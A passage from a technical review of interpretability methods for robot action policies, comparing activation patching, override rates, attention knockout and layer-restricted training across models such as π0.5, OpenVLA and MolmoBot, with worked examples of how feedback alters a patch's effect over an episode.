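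The rate also depends on the choice of vector. When hand velocity replaces the whole action, X-VLA's share of ties is 32.7% and its rate with ties included is 52.8%. GR00T N1.5's rate falls from 57.0% with action vectors to 6.7% with hand velocity, although the lower figure also includes ties and covers fewer episodes. The paper rightly advises comparing policies only within one metric. Its formula counts steps, but it presents its headline rates as shares of episodes, so it is worth checking what each percentage counts.

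An override rate also needs a baseline. The researchers replaced the donor's activations in π0.5 with random vectors of the same length. Over 50 episodes, the resulting actions had an average cosine similarity close to zero with both the donor's and the recipient's actions. The override rate with ties included was still 50%, because an action unrelated to both will always be slightly closer to one of them. A policy that the injection has merely disrupted should therefore score about 50%.

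The cosine ignores the size of a movement, so an arm that moves one millimetre toward the donor's target scores as well as one that goes all the way there. The rate also turns the degree of similarity into a yes or no. In one test of π0.5, all 35 episodes counted as following the donor, although the average cosine with the donor's actions was only 0.55.

Small errors in direction can also accumulate. If every step is 10 degrees off, the cosine is still 0.985, but after 50 steps of 1 cm the hand is almost 9 cm from where it should be. The researchers therefore compared whole paths for π0.5 with dynamic time warping, which matches points on two paths even if the robot moved at different speeds. Over 338 episodes, the injected path was closer to the donor's in 87.0% by this measure, compared with 98.5% by cosine.

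On the long tasks of LIBERO-10, the path score was 45.8% and the cosine score was 95.8%. The researchers attribute the gap to injected episodes that ended early and so resembled the shorter of the two paths. That may be right, but accumulated drift would also lower the path score while leaving the cosine high, and the comparison has only 24 episodes.

### Task success

For task success, the researcher reports how much the patch changed the success rate, which requires no reference path or choice of units. This measure matters most to someone who wants to use the robot, and it includes the grasp and everything else that $E$ leaves out.

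Success rate is weak evidence about what a patch transferred. If the success rate at picking up the apple falls from 95% to zero, the patch may have sent the arm to the banana, or the arm may be moving aimlessly. When *Not All Features Are Created Equal* repeated the test with random vectors over 200 episodes, π0.5's success rate fell from 95% to 30% on LIBERO-Goal and from 92% to zero on LIBERO-Object. The random vectors encoded no other task, so redirection to another task couldn't have caused these drops.

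Scoring both tasks helps show whether the patch has redirected the policy, which it has if apple success falls and banana success rises. Both tasks must be possible in the same scene, as in LIBERO-Goal. Even then, a redirected arm may reach the banana but fail to grasp it, and it would get the same success score as an arm moving at random. In experiments on a physical arm, the researchers instead classified each rollout as following the donor task, the recipient task or neither.

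The measured success rate also depends on when success is scored. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* reports that the unmodified MolmoBot policy succeeds in 57.4% of 1,000 pick-and-place episodes if an episode ends as soon as the object is in place, but in 49.6% of the same episodes if the object must still be there at the end. A patch that made the robot knock objects over after placing them would lower only the second rate.

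### Bins in OpenVLA

All of these measures use the action that the policy outputs, and OpenVLA rounds that action by choosing the bin with the highest score for each of the seven numbers. Suppose that for the sideways movement, bin 140 has a score of 5.0 and bin 60 has 4.6. A patch that raises the score of bin 60 by 0.3 closes most of the gap, but the policy still chooses bin 140, so every measure based on the action is zero. If the patch raises the score by 0.5 instead, the policy chooses bin 60. With the bins from the earlier example, each about 0.16 mm wide, this changes the movement by 12.5 mm. A small difference in scores can therefore determine whether the experiment shows no effect or a large one.

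Flipping one token can also change later ones, because OpenVLA generates its seven tokens in order and each depends on those before it. Suppose a patch changes the first token from bin 140 to bin 60, and the model would choose bin 90 for the second token after bin 140 but bin 200 after bin 60. The second token then changes even if the patch has no direct effect on it. To separate the two effects, a researcher can apply the patch while holding the first token at bin 140 and check whether the second still changes.

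*Not All Features Are Created Equal* provides evidence that small disturbances matter. The researchers replaced activations in the original OpenVLA with close reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features from a large learned set. The reconstructions captured 87% to 96% of the variance, but using them at any layer except the last reduced the policy's success rate to zero. The researchers attribute this to errors that shift the chosen bin and then compound over the seven tokens. They report 99.2% success for the same kind of replacement in OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous numbers, but their average over all layers and four LIBERO suites is 80.1%, against 95.4% without the replacement. The contrast between the two models supports their explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bins because OpenVLA-OFT also differs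 in its attention pattern and its use of action chunks.

Reading the scores before the policy chooses a bin avoids the all-or-nothing problem. When the scores have two clear peaks, such as bins 60 and 140, the difference between the two peak scores is a measure similar to "Rome" minus "Paris". The probability-weighted average of the bins also changes smoothly, but it may be bin 100, a movement between the two fruits that the policy would never choose.

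### Noise in flow-matching policies

π0.5 has no bins, but its actions vary with the noise they start from. Suppose the hand moves 3 cm left with one noise sample and 5 cm left with another. If a researcher uses the first sample without the patch and the second with it, a patch that does nothing will appear to have moved the hand by 2 cm. Using the same sample in both runs removes this error. The effect of a real patch may still vary with the noise, which is why it helps to average over several shared samples.

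Noise causes a more specific problem when a patch overwrites the last layers of the action expert. Normally, the expert looks at the current mixture of noise and movement at each of its ten refinement steps and corrects its course. If the patch supplies the donor's activations at the final layer, the expert outputs the donor's directions $v_k^d$ whatever the current mixture is. Writing $x_0^d$ and $x_0^r$ for the starting noise of the two runs, the donor's action is $a^d$ and the patched run produces $x^{\text{patch}}$:

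$$a^d = x_0^d + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k^d, \qquad x^{\text{patch}} = x_0^r + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k^d = a^d + (x_0^r - x_0^d).$$

The patched run therefore reproduces the donor's action plus the difference between the two noise samples. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* derives this result and checks it in simulation. With the donor's noise, the patched action matched the donor's exactly. With fresh noise, the error was 2.18 in one draw and 3.73 in another, for an action of length 1.03.

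On the physical arm, the extra term weakened the override and exaggerated the gripper commands, so the researchers removed it by reusing the donor's noise. Their simulated injections still contain the term. The override rate can stay high anyway, presumably because random offsets don't push the actions toward either task over a whole episode, but the term would affect a measure of distance much more.

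### Mixed units and the choice of measure

An action combines distances, angles and a gripper command, but $E$ and $R$ use only the hand's position, so a patch that makes the gripper close too early can ruin the grasp and still score zero. The cosine between two whole actions includes every component, but it depends on the units. If positions are in metres and the gripper command is −1 or 1, moving 2 cm left and moving 2 cm right, both with the gripper open, have a cosine of 0.999 because the gripper command is so much larger than the movements.

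*STAGE*'s scaling avoids this but can overstate rare events. If a policy closes the gripper in half of its actions, changing the command from open to closed adds 2 standard deviations. If it closes the gripper in only a tenth of them, the same change adds 3.3, which alone exceeds the OpenVLA threshold of 2.285. Reporting position, rotation and gripper separately, as well as any combined score, is safer.

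The apple and banana example can show how far the measures diverge. The hand again starts at (5, −10), with the apple at (0, 0) and the banana at (10, 0). In this same scene, the hand reaches for the apple in the recipient run and for the banana in the donor run. In the override column, the whole reach counts as a single action.

| Patched hand ends at | $E$ | Displacement from original (cm) | Override verdict | Apple picked up |
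|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), at the banana | 1.0 | 10.0 | donor | no |
| (4, 6), past both fruits | 0.4 | 7.2 | recipient | no |
| (5.5, −9), barely moved toward the banana | 0.55 | 10.5 | donor | no |
| (5, −10), frozen | 0.5 | 11.2 | undefined | no |
| (−10, 0), beyond the apple | −1.0 | 10.0 | recipient | no |

$E$ is the best of these measures for locating the activations that redirect a reach, provided that the researcher also examines $R$ and the individual paths. The scaled distance is suited to testing whether a policy responds to a change at all, including in its wrist and gripper. For a whole episode, the override rate shows whose movements the policy's movements resemble, but interpreting it also requires the share of ties, a random-vector control and a comparison of full paths. Task success is the right measure of whether the robot can still do the job.

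## What single-step patching shows about the route from image and instruction to action

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* uses the apple-and-banana comparisons A, B and C to trace how π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot turn a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple" into a movement such as a reach to the left. In the early layers of the backbone, the image tokens carry the layout of the scene and the noun carries the identity of the requested object. In later layers, other tokens carry that object's location, which the action expert reads from a few neighbouring layers.

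This account is based on patches made only at the first moment of an episode. Experiments that cut attention links, altered instructions or patched OpenVLA support parts of the account and complicate others.

### From layout and object to location

Patching the image tokens in early layers can redirect the reach almost completely. When the fruits are swapped in the donor's scene, as in A and C, copying the tokens from one camera gives an $E$ close to 1. That camera is the exterior one in MolmoAct2 and the wrist camera in π0.5 and MolmoBot. The arm goes to where the apple lies in the donor's image, as the causal model predicts if the patch transfers the layout. The effect fades in deeper layers, presumably because other tokens already contain information about the layout by then, and patching the image tokens no longer changes them.

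Patching the noun in the early layers changes which object the policy selects. Comparison A shows this best, because the patched arm goes right, to the banana in its own scene, although the donor run reached left. Patching the noun also redirects the reach in comparison B. In MolmoAct2, it has little effect in comparison C, where both runs name the same fruit. The noun, like the image tokens, has less influence in later layers.

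The evidence that the text tokens hold a location comes mainly from comparison C, where the two runs have identical instructions. Patching these tokens can therefore change the reach only if they hold information from the image. Patching them in the deeper layers does change the reach, while the same patches have little effect in comparison A. The causal model predicts this pattern for $G$, the target location.

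In MolmoAct2, a handful of text tokens carry most of this effect. The researchers built up sets of tokens one at a time, each time adding the token that helped most, until patching the set kept at least 75% of the effect of patching all 79 text tokens in the search. At layer 18 they needed only four:

- the target noun
- the full stop at the end of the task sentence
- the "The" that follows it
- the "the" in "the current state of the robot".

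Together these four keep 89% of the effect. A full stop can help direct a robot arm because every token after the noun can attend to both the noun and the image, and can therefore hold the result of combining the two.

The sets then grow to 10 or 11 tokens at layers 19 to 21 and keep 76% to 77% of the effect. At layer 22, the set shrinks to five tokens and still keeps 77%. These are the token from which the model reads out the action and four tokens at sentence boundaries. Patching the readout token alone works best around layers 22 and 23.

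The search finds one sufficient set of tokens, but other tokens may hold copies of the same information. When the researchers tested the sets on three new noise seeds, the sets kept 72% to 90% of the effect, but these tests used the same 13 object pairs and the same prompt. It is unknown whether a full stop would matter as much in a prompt with different wording.

### Attention masks and where the location forms

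Because the image tokens in MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot cannot attend to the instruction, only the text and readout tokens can represent the requested object's location. In π0.5, the image tokens can attend to the instruction, and they do carry this location. Patching them at intermediate layers redirects the reach even in comparison B, where both runs use the same image.

Patching gives very similar maps for MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, even though MolmoBot learned from simulated demonstrations and MolmoAct2 from real ones, and their action experts attend to the backbone in different ways. This supports the view that the attention mask determines where the location forms. The evidence isn't conclusive, because π0.5 also differs from the other two in its backbone and training.

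Attention knockout provides a separate check. *VLA-Trace* used it on π0.5 and OpenVLA in full rollouts, with 200 episodes for each combination of policy, LIBERO suite and setting. Some knockouts applied while the backbone processed its input. In π0.5, they stopped image and text tokens from attending to each other. In OpenVLA, they removed access to the image while the model processed the prompt. Other knockouts stopped the action tokens from attending to the text or to the image. All the knockouts in the table apply to every layer, and the figures are success rates in percent.

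| | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **π0.5**, no cut | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Image and text cut off from each other | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Action cut off from text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Both of these cuts | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| Action cut off from image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **OpenVLA**, no cut | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| No image while processing the prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
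| Action cut off from text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Action cut off from image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

*VLA-Trace* concludes that the route from image to action dominates in π0.5 and limits the role of language, but the results on LIBERO-Goal suggest a different interpretation. The tasks in that suite share a scene, so the policy needs the instruction to know what to do. Cutting the action tokens off from the text does not reduce success there, but cutting the image and text tokens off from each other reduces it to 11.5%, about as large a drop as Jiang and colleagues found with random instructions. Once that link is cut, direct access to the text adds only about one percentage point. The instruction therefore matters, and it seems to reach the action through the image tokens, which is where patching in π0.5 found the location.

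OpenVLA has its image tokens before the text and depends on the text positions instead. The policy fails in every suite when the action is cut off from those positions. With the action cut off from the image, it still completes 44.0% of LIBERO-Spatial episodes, so some information about the layout must already have reached the text positions. This is expected if OpenVLA forms the location in the same place as MolmoBot and MolmoAct2.

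Tokens with no meaning of their own may matter in π0.5 too. Blocking the action expert from attending to any of the text lowers average performance across the four suites by almost 14 points, but blocking only the words of the instruction lowers it by 1.3. Most of the loss must come from the remaining text tokens, a start marker and a newline. They may hold information about the task, as the full stop does in MolmoAct2, or the action expert may simply work badly when it can't attend to tokens that were always available in training.

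Knocking out a connection can do damage beyond removing the information it carries. On LIBERO-10, cutting π0.5's image and text off from each other reduces success to zero, but success recovers to 71.5% when the action is cut off from the text as well. The extra cut gives the policy no new information, so the likeliest explanation is that text tokens processed without the image become misleading and the extra cut keeps them from reaching the action expert. A score of zero in the table therefore shows that the policy fails under a particular cut, and it may exaggerate how much information the connection normally carries.

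### The layers that the action expert reads

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* ran 144,768 interface patches and averaged $E$ over comparisons B and C to find where the location passes to the action expert.

| | Best single layer | Best window of three layers |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | over 0.50 | close to 0.70 |
| π0.5 | over 0.35 | over 0.70 |
| MolmoAct2 | nearly 0.30 | over 0.40 |

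In MolmoBot, patching has the largest effect at layer 24 of 36, and patching most other layers alone has little effect. In comparison A, the average shift never exceeds 0.022 in either direction at any layer or window in any of the three policies.

That near-zero result also helps address a weakness of $E$, which is about 0.5 when a patch merely freezes the arm. The donor run in comparison A differs from the recipient run in both picture and instruction, so the patch inserts many unfamiliar values. The arm still moves to its original target, as it should if the expert has received the location it already had.

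Because these patches replace every token position at once, the expert might be computing the location itself from the donor's layout and object. The researchers therefore patched only the image tokens, only the noun, or all the text at the backbone layers the expert reads from. In comparison A, none of these patches shifted the path by more than 0.05, while in B and C, patching at the same layers shifted it by 0.42 to 0.88. If the expert were combining a layout from the image tokens with an object from the noun, patching just one of them should have sent the arm right in A. Neither patch did, so the backbone has probably computed the location before the expert reads it.

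The study concludes that one to three adjacent layers account for most of the backbone's influence on the action. This describes MolmoBot and π0.5 better than MolmoAct2, where patching the best window moves the path less than halfway to the other object. The researchers also patched every connection except the strongest ones. Leaving those out reduced the shift considerably, but the paper acknowledges that an appreciable effect remained, so the narrow band is the strongest route to the action but not the only one.

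*VLA-Trace* found a similar concentration in π0.5 on LIBERO-10. Blocking the action tokens from the image at only the most vulnerable layer reduced success to 4.0%. In OpenVLA, which has no separate action expert, cutting the action off from the text reduced success to zero at several layers, so it depends on the text across more of the network.

### Policies that read only a few layers

If a narrow band of layers carries the location, a policy should work without the expert's connections to other layers. The researchers built versions of MolmoBot whose expert reads only layer 24 or layers 23 to 25. They trained some starting from the vision-language model Molmo2-4B and made others by training the released policy for 50,000 more steps. Every version attempted the same 3,000 simulated episodes, 1,000 for each of three tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

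| Layers the expert reads | Training | Pick | Pick and place | Place next to | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | released policy | 62.0 | 57.4 | 21.2 | 46.9 |
| 23–25 | from the beginning | 57.7 | 59.2 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| 24 | from the beginning | 63.0 | 53.0 | 20.8 | 45.6 |
| 23–25 | adapted | 56.8 | 55.4 | 23.1 | 45.1 |
| 24 | adapted | 54.7 | 54.0 | 24.9 | 44.5 |
| 12 | adapted | 25.7 | 20.9 | 6.9 | 17.8 |

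The policy that reads layers 23 to 25 matches the original on average, although it is 4.3 points worse at picking and makes up the difference on the other two tasks. In the two placing columns, an episode counts as a success as soon as the object is in position. Requiring the object to still be there at the end lowers the averages to 42.2% for the original and 42.1% for the restricted policy, so the two still match.

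The restricted policy also runs faster. The expert takes no input from layers above 25, so the backbone can stop there. Stopping there and using fewer connections cuts the estimated computation by 33% and reduces the time to produce an action chunk from 311 to 209 milliseconds.

The layer-12 control scored 17.8%, almost 27 points below the adapted layer-24 policy's 44.5%. This comparison is fairer than one with the 46.7% result because both policies had the same 50,000 steps of adaptation. But the released policy made little use of layer 12, so the control's expert had more to relearn in those steps than an expert that kept layer 24. Training a layer-12 policy from the beginning would remove this handicap. Testing a few more layers would also help, because with only one control we can't tell whether the expert needs layer 24 in particular or would do just as well with layer 20 or 30.

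For the real-robot test, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of π0.5 on DROID recordings, one with all 18 connections and one whose expert could attend to the backbone only at layers 14 to 16. The restricted policy succeeded in 67 of 100 trials and the original in 64. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77), but a rough 95% interval runs from 10 points worse to 16 points better for the restricted policy, so a moderate loss is still possible. Results varied a lot by task. The restricted policy put a marker in a mug in 10 of 20 trials, compared with 15 for the original, but put a mug in a bin in 8 of 10, compared with 3.

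The restricted π0.5 also completed its successful trials faster, in 26.5 seconds compared with 34.9 for the original (the median for each task, averaged over the seven tasks). The restriction saves only about 5% of π0.5's computation, which is too little to explain the difference. The researchers conjecture that representations in layers 14 to 16 may be less prone to overfitting.

These results are useful for designing robot policies, but they are weaker evidence about how the released policies work. All the restricted policies were trained further, and training can move information to layers the expert can still read. Suppose the released MolmoBot gets the object's location from layer 24 and when to close the gripper from layer 8. A policy that can read only layers 23 to 25 could learn to carry both there. It would then succeed just as often, even though the released policy depends on layer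 8.

The same objection applies to the paper's argument about the later parts of a task. Since the restricted policies go on to grasp, place and stack objects, the researchers argue that those phases probably don't need a fundamentally different set of connections from the one used at the start of an episode. But these policies were retrained, so their success shows only that a policy can learn to do these things through the narrow band. A more direct test would be to block the other 33 connections in the released MolmoBot, without any retraining, and see where in the task it fails.

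### Altered instructions in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7

Wulff and Cangelosi studied the action expert after it has received information from the backbone. For each kind of altered instruction, they measured how patching a layer changed the flow-matching loss, which is the squared error in the network's predicted direction.

Patching every layer and token one by one requires a separate run each time, so they began with a cheaper estimate called attribution patching. Let $a$ be an activation in the run with the altered instruction, $a^{\ast}$ the same activation with the original instruction, and $L$ the loss. The estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $a^{\ast}$ is

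$$(a^{\ast} - a)\cdot \nabla_a L.$$

The gradient $\nabla_a L$ is the rate at which the loss changes for small changes in $a$. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute the estimate for every position. The estimate is accurate only if the loss is nearly linear between $a$ and $a^{\ast}$. For example, if the loss were $a^2$, moving $a$ from 1 to −1 would leave the loss unchanged, but the estimate would be a decrease of 4.

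According to these estimates, inverting a direction, such as "left" to "right", had the largest effect in the early layers of both experts, especially at layer 1 in π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 in GR00T N1.7. GR00T was more sensitive to changed nouns than to changed verbs, while π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to verbs. In GR00T, replacing a noun with a synonym had nearly the same effect as replacing it with an object absent from the scene. An empty instruction had the strongest effect in GR00T's late layers. The estimates for GR00T rose and fell every second layer, following the pattern of its cross-attention layers.

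The researchers then checked selected layers with real patches. The estimates and real patches had a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T, but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the direction was inverted, the estimates at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 were slightly positive, at 0.0013 or less, while the real patches gave much larger negative values. The estimated map of π0.5 is therefore unreliable, although the real patches also show the early layers reacting strongly.

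It is also unclear what the sign of an effect means. Under the paper's formula for activation patching, a patch that brings the output closer to the demonstration should score below zero. But the method section defines the reported effect the other way round, as the change caused by inserting the altered activation. The size of an effect and the layer where it occurs are safer to use than its direction.

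The early peak in π0.5's expert and the band at layers 14 to 16 do not necessarily conflict, because the experiments measured different things. $E$ measures only which of two places the hand is heading for, while the flow-matching loss covers the whole action, including the wrist and gripper, at any moment of the task. A changed verb could affect how the robot moves without changing where it goes. The two studies also used different versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and the other running on a DROID setup.

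Wulff and Cangelosi also compared activations with and without the altered instruction, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same inputs resemble one another in both sets. In GR00T, instructions with inverted directions had some of the largest estimated effects on the loss but changed the CKA score very little. The researchers suggest this is because words such as "left" and "right" have similar representations. Whatever the reason, a small change in the activations can have a large effect on the action, though the opposite seems to happen in OpenVLA.

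### A readable target that does not redirect OpenVLA

*STAGE* defines the semantic-action gap as the percentage of cases in which a model can recover the requested target, minus the percentage in which the policy's action changes by more than rewording would explain. When the researchers replaced the target's name in OpenVLA's instructions, the target was recoverable in 100% of cases, but the action changed by more than that threshold in 6.8%, a gap of 93.2 points. The gap for Octo was 57.3 points.

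In this calculation, Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, identified the target, and OpenVLA produced the action. A large gap could therefore mean only that Qwen2.5-VL can identify the target named in the instruction and OpenVLA can't. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes on OpenVLA's activations. The probes identified the named target perfectly at layers 8 and 16 and at the final layer. But they did equally well without the image, so they may just have been detecting a word in the prompt.

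A harder test used instructions such as "pick up the object to the right of the black bowl", which never name the target. The probe recovered the change of target in all 180 test pairs with both the image and the instruction, but in only 59.4% with the instruction alone and 65.6% with shuffled images. OpenVLA's activations therefore combine information from the instruction and the scene, but only 9.4% of its actions changed by more than the threshold.

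A simplified calculation shows how a target can be readable without affecting the movement. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the donor's activation and the recipient's. A linear probe reads the activation along a direction $p$, and the rest of the network responds to small changes through a matrix $J$:

$$\text{change in probe reading} = p\cdot\delta, \qquad \text{change in action} \approx J\delta.$$

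The probe can find any direction along which activations for the two targets differ, and its training doesn't favor directions that the later layers use. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for the object's name and one for the target location, and the later layers use only the second. If the runs differ only in the first number, the probe can distinguish them every time, but copying the donor's activation won't change the arm's movement.

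This may partly explain why the preliminary layer-16 patch in *STAGE*, described in the first section, failed to redirect OpenVLA. Over 100 pairs of instructions, the patch moved the action by 1.135 on average but left it farther from the other target's action than before (1.344, compared with 1.290). Only 37% of the patched actions moved toward the other target's action. Seven of the 100 patched actions differed from the original by more than the rewording threshold, compared with 8 when the researchers changed the instruction itself.

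Treating the three averages as the sides of a triangle gives a rough equivalent of $E$:

$$\frac{1.135^2 + 1.290^2 - 1.344^2}{2 \times 1.290^2} \approx 0.34.$$

A value of 0.34 is no evidence that the patch redirected the action, even a third of the way, because three unrelated actions, all equally far apart, would score 0.5.

The choice of token positions to patch could explain much of this failure, but *STAGE* does not state which positions it patched. Replacing the layer-16 activations across the entire prompt should make at least the first of the seven action tokens match the donor's. The patched action ended up so far from the donor's that the patch probably covered only some positions. If OpenVLA works like MolmoAct2, a patch to the noun at a middle layer may come after later tokens have used the old noun, and a patch to any single later token would transfer only part of the location.

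The donor runs are a bigger problem. In 92 of the 100 pairs, changing the instruction moved OpenVLA's action by no more than the rewording threshold, so even a perfect patch would have changed little. In the other eight, the donor's arm may not have been heading for the requested object. The instruction affected OpenVLA so weakly in these scenes that 91.0% of actions stayed within the threshold when the researchers replaced the instruction with a blank.

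That seems to conflict with the knockout results, in which OpenVLA failed every episode once its action tokens could not attend to the text. The versions of OpenVLA may differ, and a small change in one action can have a larger effect over a whole episode. Both results could also hold if the text positions carry information about the scene as well as the instruction. Blocking attention to them would then remove both, while a blank instruction would leave the scene information in place.

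## How feedback from the environment changes the effect of a patch

The single-step experiments leave out what happens after the robot moves and the policy receives a new image. After a patch that shifts the hand 2 cm toward the banana, the policy may correct the shift within a few steps, the arm may stay 2 cm off course, or the robot may end up grasping the banana.

### Four effects of the same patch

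Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$, including the positions of the arm and the fruits, and let $h_t$ be the activation at the site that the researcher patches. With $\ell$ as the instruction, the loop is

$$o_t = C(s_t), \qquad h_t = \phi(o_t, \ell), \qquad a_t = \psi(h_t, o_t, \ell), \qquad s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t).$$

The cameras and sensors $C$ turn the state into an observation $o_t$, the early part of the network $\phi$ turns the observation into an activation, the rest of the network $\psi$ turns the activation into an action, and the physics $F$ turns the action into a new state. $\psi$ also takes $o_t$ and $\ell$ as inputs because they can still affect the action through routes that bypass the patched site.

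"The effect of a patch" can mean any of four quantities. Let $Y$ be an outcome of the whole episode, such as the hand's final position or whether the task succeeded.

- The one-step effect is the change in the action when the patch replaces $h_t$ and the observation stays fixed: $\psi(h^d, o_t, \ell) - \psi(h_t, o_t, \ell)$.
- The single-patch episode effect is the change in $Y$ when the patch acts at one step and the policy then continues unpatched from whatever state results.
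- The recorded-donor episode effect is the change in $Y$ when the researcher writes in $\phi(o_t^d, \ell_d)$ at every step, where $o_t^d$ is the observation at step $t$ of the donor's own episode.
- The recomputed-donor episode effect is the change in $Y$ when the researcher writes in $\phi(o_t, \ell_d)$ at every step, where $o_t$ is the recipient's current observation.

The normalized trajectory shift $E$ and the score that Wulff and Cangelosi compute from a single forward pass both measure a one-step effect. Activation injection measures a recorded-donor episode effect.

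To see how the last two differ, suppose that at step 30 the donor's hand is above the banana while the recipient's hand has barely moved. Recorded activations come from the donor's image, which shows the hand above the banana, whereas recomputed activations come from the recipient's own image combined with the donor's instruction.

Recomputing the donor's activations takes an extra forward pass at every step. If a researcher replaces every token position at one layer of OpenVLA with recomputed activations, the policy does exactly what it would do if given the donor's instruction, so only a partial patch, such as one on the noun alone, is informative. If the donor differs in layout rather than instruction, the researcher needs an image of the swapped fruits with the arm in the recipient's current position. A simulator can render that image, but on a real robot someone would have to stop the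 arm and move the fruits at every step.

### A hand on a line

A one-dimensional example makes the differences easy to calculate. It is invented for illustration and does not come from any of the studies. A hand moves along a line, and at each step the policy covers half of the remaining distance to the goal $g$:

$$x' = x + 0.5\,(g - x).$$

The hand starts at 0 with a goal of 10. It moves to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375, and keeps getting closer to 10.

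Suppose a patch adds 2 to the first movement only. The hand then goes to 7, 8.5, 9.25 and 9.625, which differ from the unpatched positions by 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The patch has a one-step effect of 2 but no effect on the final position.

Now suppose a patch adds 1 to every movement. The hand settles at 12, where the policy's correction of −1 cancels the added movement. The one-step effect is half as large as before, but the hand stays 2 units from the goal. Feedback still limits the error, since 20 uncorrected additions of 1 would have moved the hand by 20.

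When the patched activation comes from a donor run, the outcome also depends on whether that activation represents the goal, the next movement or the next position to move to. For example, the donor might start at 0 with a goal of −10 and move by −5, −2.5, −1.25 and so on, while the recipient starts at 3.

| Recorded donor quantity written in at every step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | End |
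|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | −3.5 | −6.75 | −8.38 | −9.19 | −10 |
| Movement | −2 | −4.5 | −5.75 | −6.38 | −7 |
| Absolute position target | −5 | −7.5 | −8.75 | −9.38 | −10 |

When the patch replays the donor's movements, the recipient keeps its 3-unit head start to the end. If the researcher instead recomputes the donor's activations from the recipient's current position, all three patches produce the path in the first row. Recorded and recomputed activations therefore lead to different final positions only when the site holds a movement.

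Bumping the hand partway through would distinguish a patched goal from a series of position targets, which the final position alone doesn't do. If someone knocks the hand 4 units to the right after step 2, a policy with a patched goal removes half of the error at each step. Replaying position targets removes all of the error at the next step. Replaying movements never removes the error, so in that case the hand ends at −3.

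For the same reason, the two runs shouldn't always start from the same position. If the recipient had also started at 0, all three rows would end at −10. In LIBERO, π0.5 outputs changes in position, so a patch that fully replaced its actions with the donor's would behave like the second row. A researcher who used identical starting positions couldn't distinguish that result from the other two rows.

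### When an effect fades, persists or grows

For a small deviation $d_t$ from the unpatched path, the loop gives approximately

$$d_{t+1} \approx \lambda\, d_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}.$$

The first term is the effect of the physics on the deviation, and the second is the effect of the policy's response to it. In the example, $\lambda = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the deviation halves at each step. If the policy didn't react to the hand's position, $\lambda$ would be 1 and the deviation would stay the same size.

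Deviations can also grow. Suppose the hand starts midway between the apple and the banana, and the policy ignores the instruction and heads for whichever fruit is nearer. If each step increases the hand's distance from the midpoint by half, $\lambda$ is 1.5. A 1 mm push then grows to about 13 cm in 12 steps, unless the hand reaches a fruit first. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves a similar result for a specially constructed control problem, in which the expected gap between two sequences of states grows by at least a constant factor per step, up to a cap and a small correction term.

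Some effects persist because an event can't be undone. Suppose the hand on the line has a gripper that closes once, just after step 6, and the grasp succeeds if the hand is then within 0.5 of the object at 10. Without a patch, the hand is at 9.84 and the grasp succeeds. If a patch pushes one movement back by 2 at step 3 or earlier, the policy has time to correct enough of the error for the grasp to succeed. If the patch acts at step 4, 5 or 6, the grasp fails. The hand still drifts to 10 afterwards, so comparing final positions would show almost no effect even though the grasp failed.

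A small push can do more harm than a large one if it lasts. Adding 0.4 to every movement has only a fifth of the one-step effect of the harmless early push, but it puts the hand at 10.63 when the gripper closes, and the grasp fails. Tolerances can also be tight on real robots. When *Not All Features Are Created Equal* replayed recorded activations on a physical arm, moving the object by about a centimetre made the grasp fail.

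In the example, late errors do more damage because early ones have time to fade, but in GR00T N1.5, early errors did more damage. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* removed this policy's sparse-autoencoder features during different parts of an episode, in 160 conditions where it always succeeded without the intervention.

| When the features were missing | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Long | LIBERO-Object | All conditions |
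|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episode | 73.1% | 53.8% | 93.9% | 69.5% |
| Early part | 73.2% | 55.6% | 94.0% | 70.3% |
| Middle part | 92.7% | 75.3% | 95.0% | 86.2% |
| Late part | 92.4% | 75.9% | 95.3% | 86.4% |

Removing the features early reduced success about as much as removing them throughout. Either the policy couldn't recover from the states its early errors led to, or the features have larger one-step effects early on, perhaps because the policy is then choosing where to go. We can't tell which explanation is right from success rates alone, but measuring the one-step effect in each part of the episode would help.

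Removing the features throughout the episode left 69.5% success, well above the roughly 52% (0.703 × 0.862 × 0.864) expected if removing them in each of the three parts caused failures independently. The same tasks and features are probably fragile whenever the intervention happens. The sensitive period also varies between policies. Steering π0.5 did the most damage while the arm was carrying the object.

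*STAGE* provides some evidence that the first action predicts the rest of an episode. It reports 300 pairs of 20-step rollouts with a version of OpenVLA trained on LIBERO tasks. Both runs in a pair started from the same state, but one had an instruction that requested a different target. The arm approached the new target in 69.7% of runs with the new instruction and 79.7% of runs with the old one, so changing the instruction did not redirect the arm. But when the first action pointed toward the new target, the arm was more likely to approach it later. The first action need not be the cause, because if the new target lies on the arm's usual path, the first action will point toward it and the arm will approach it anyway.

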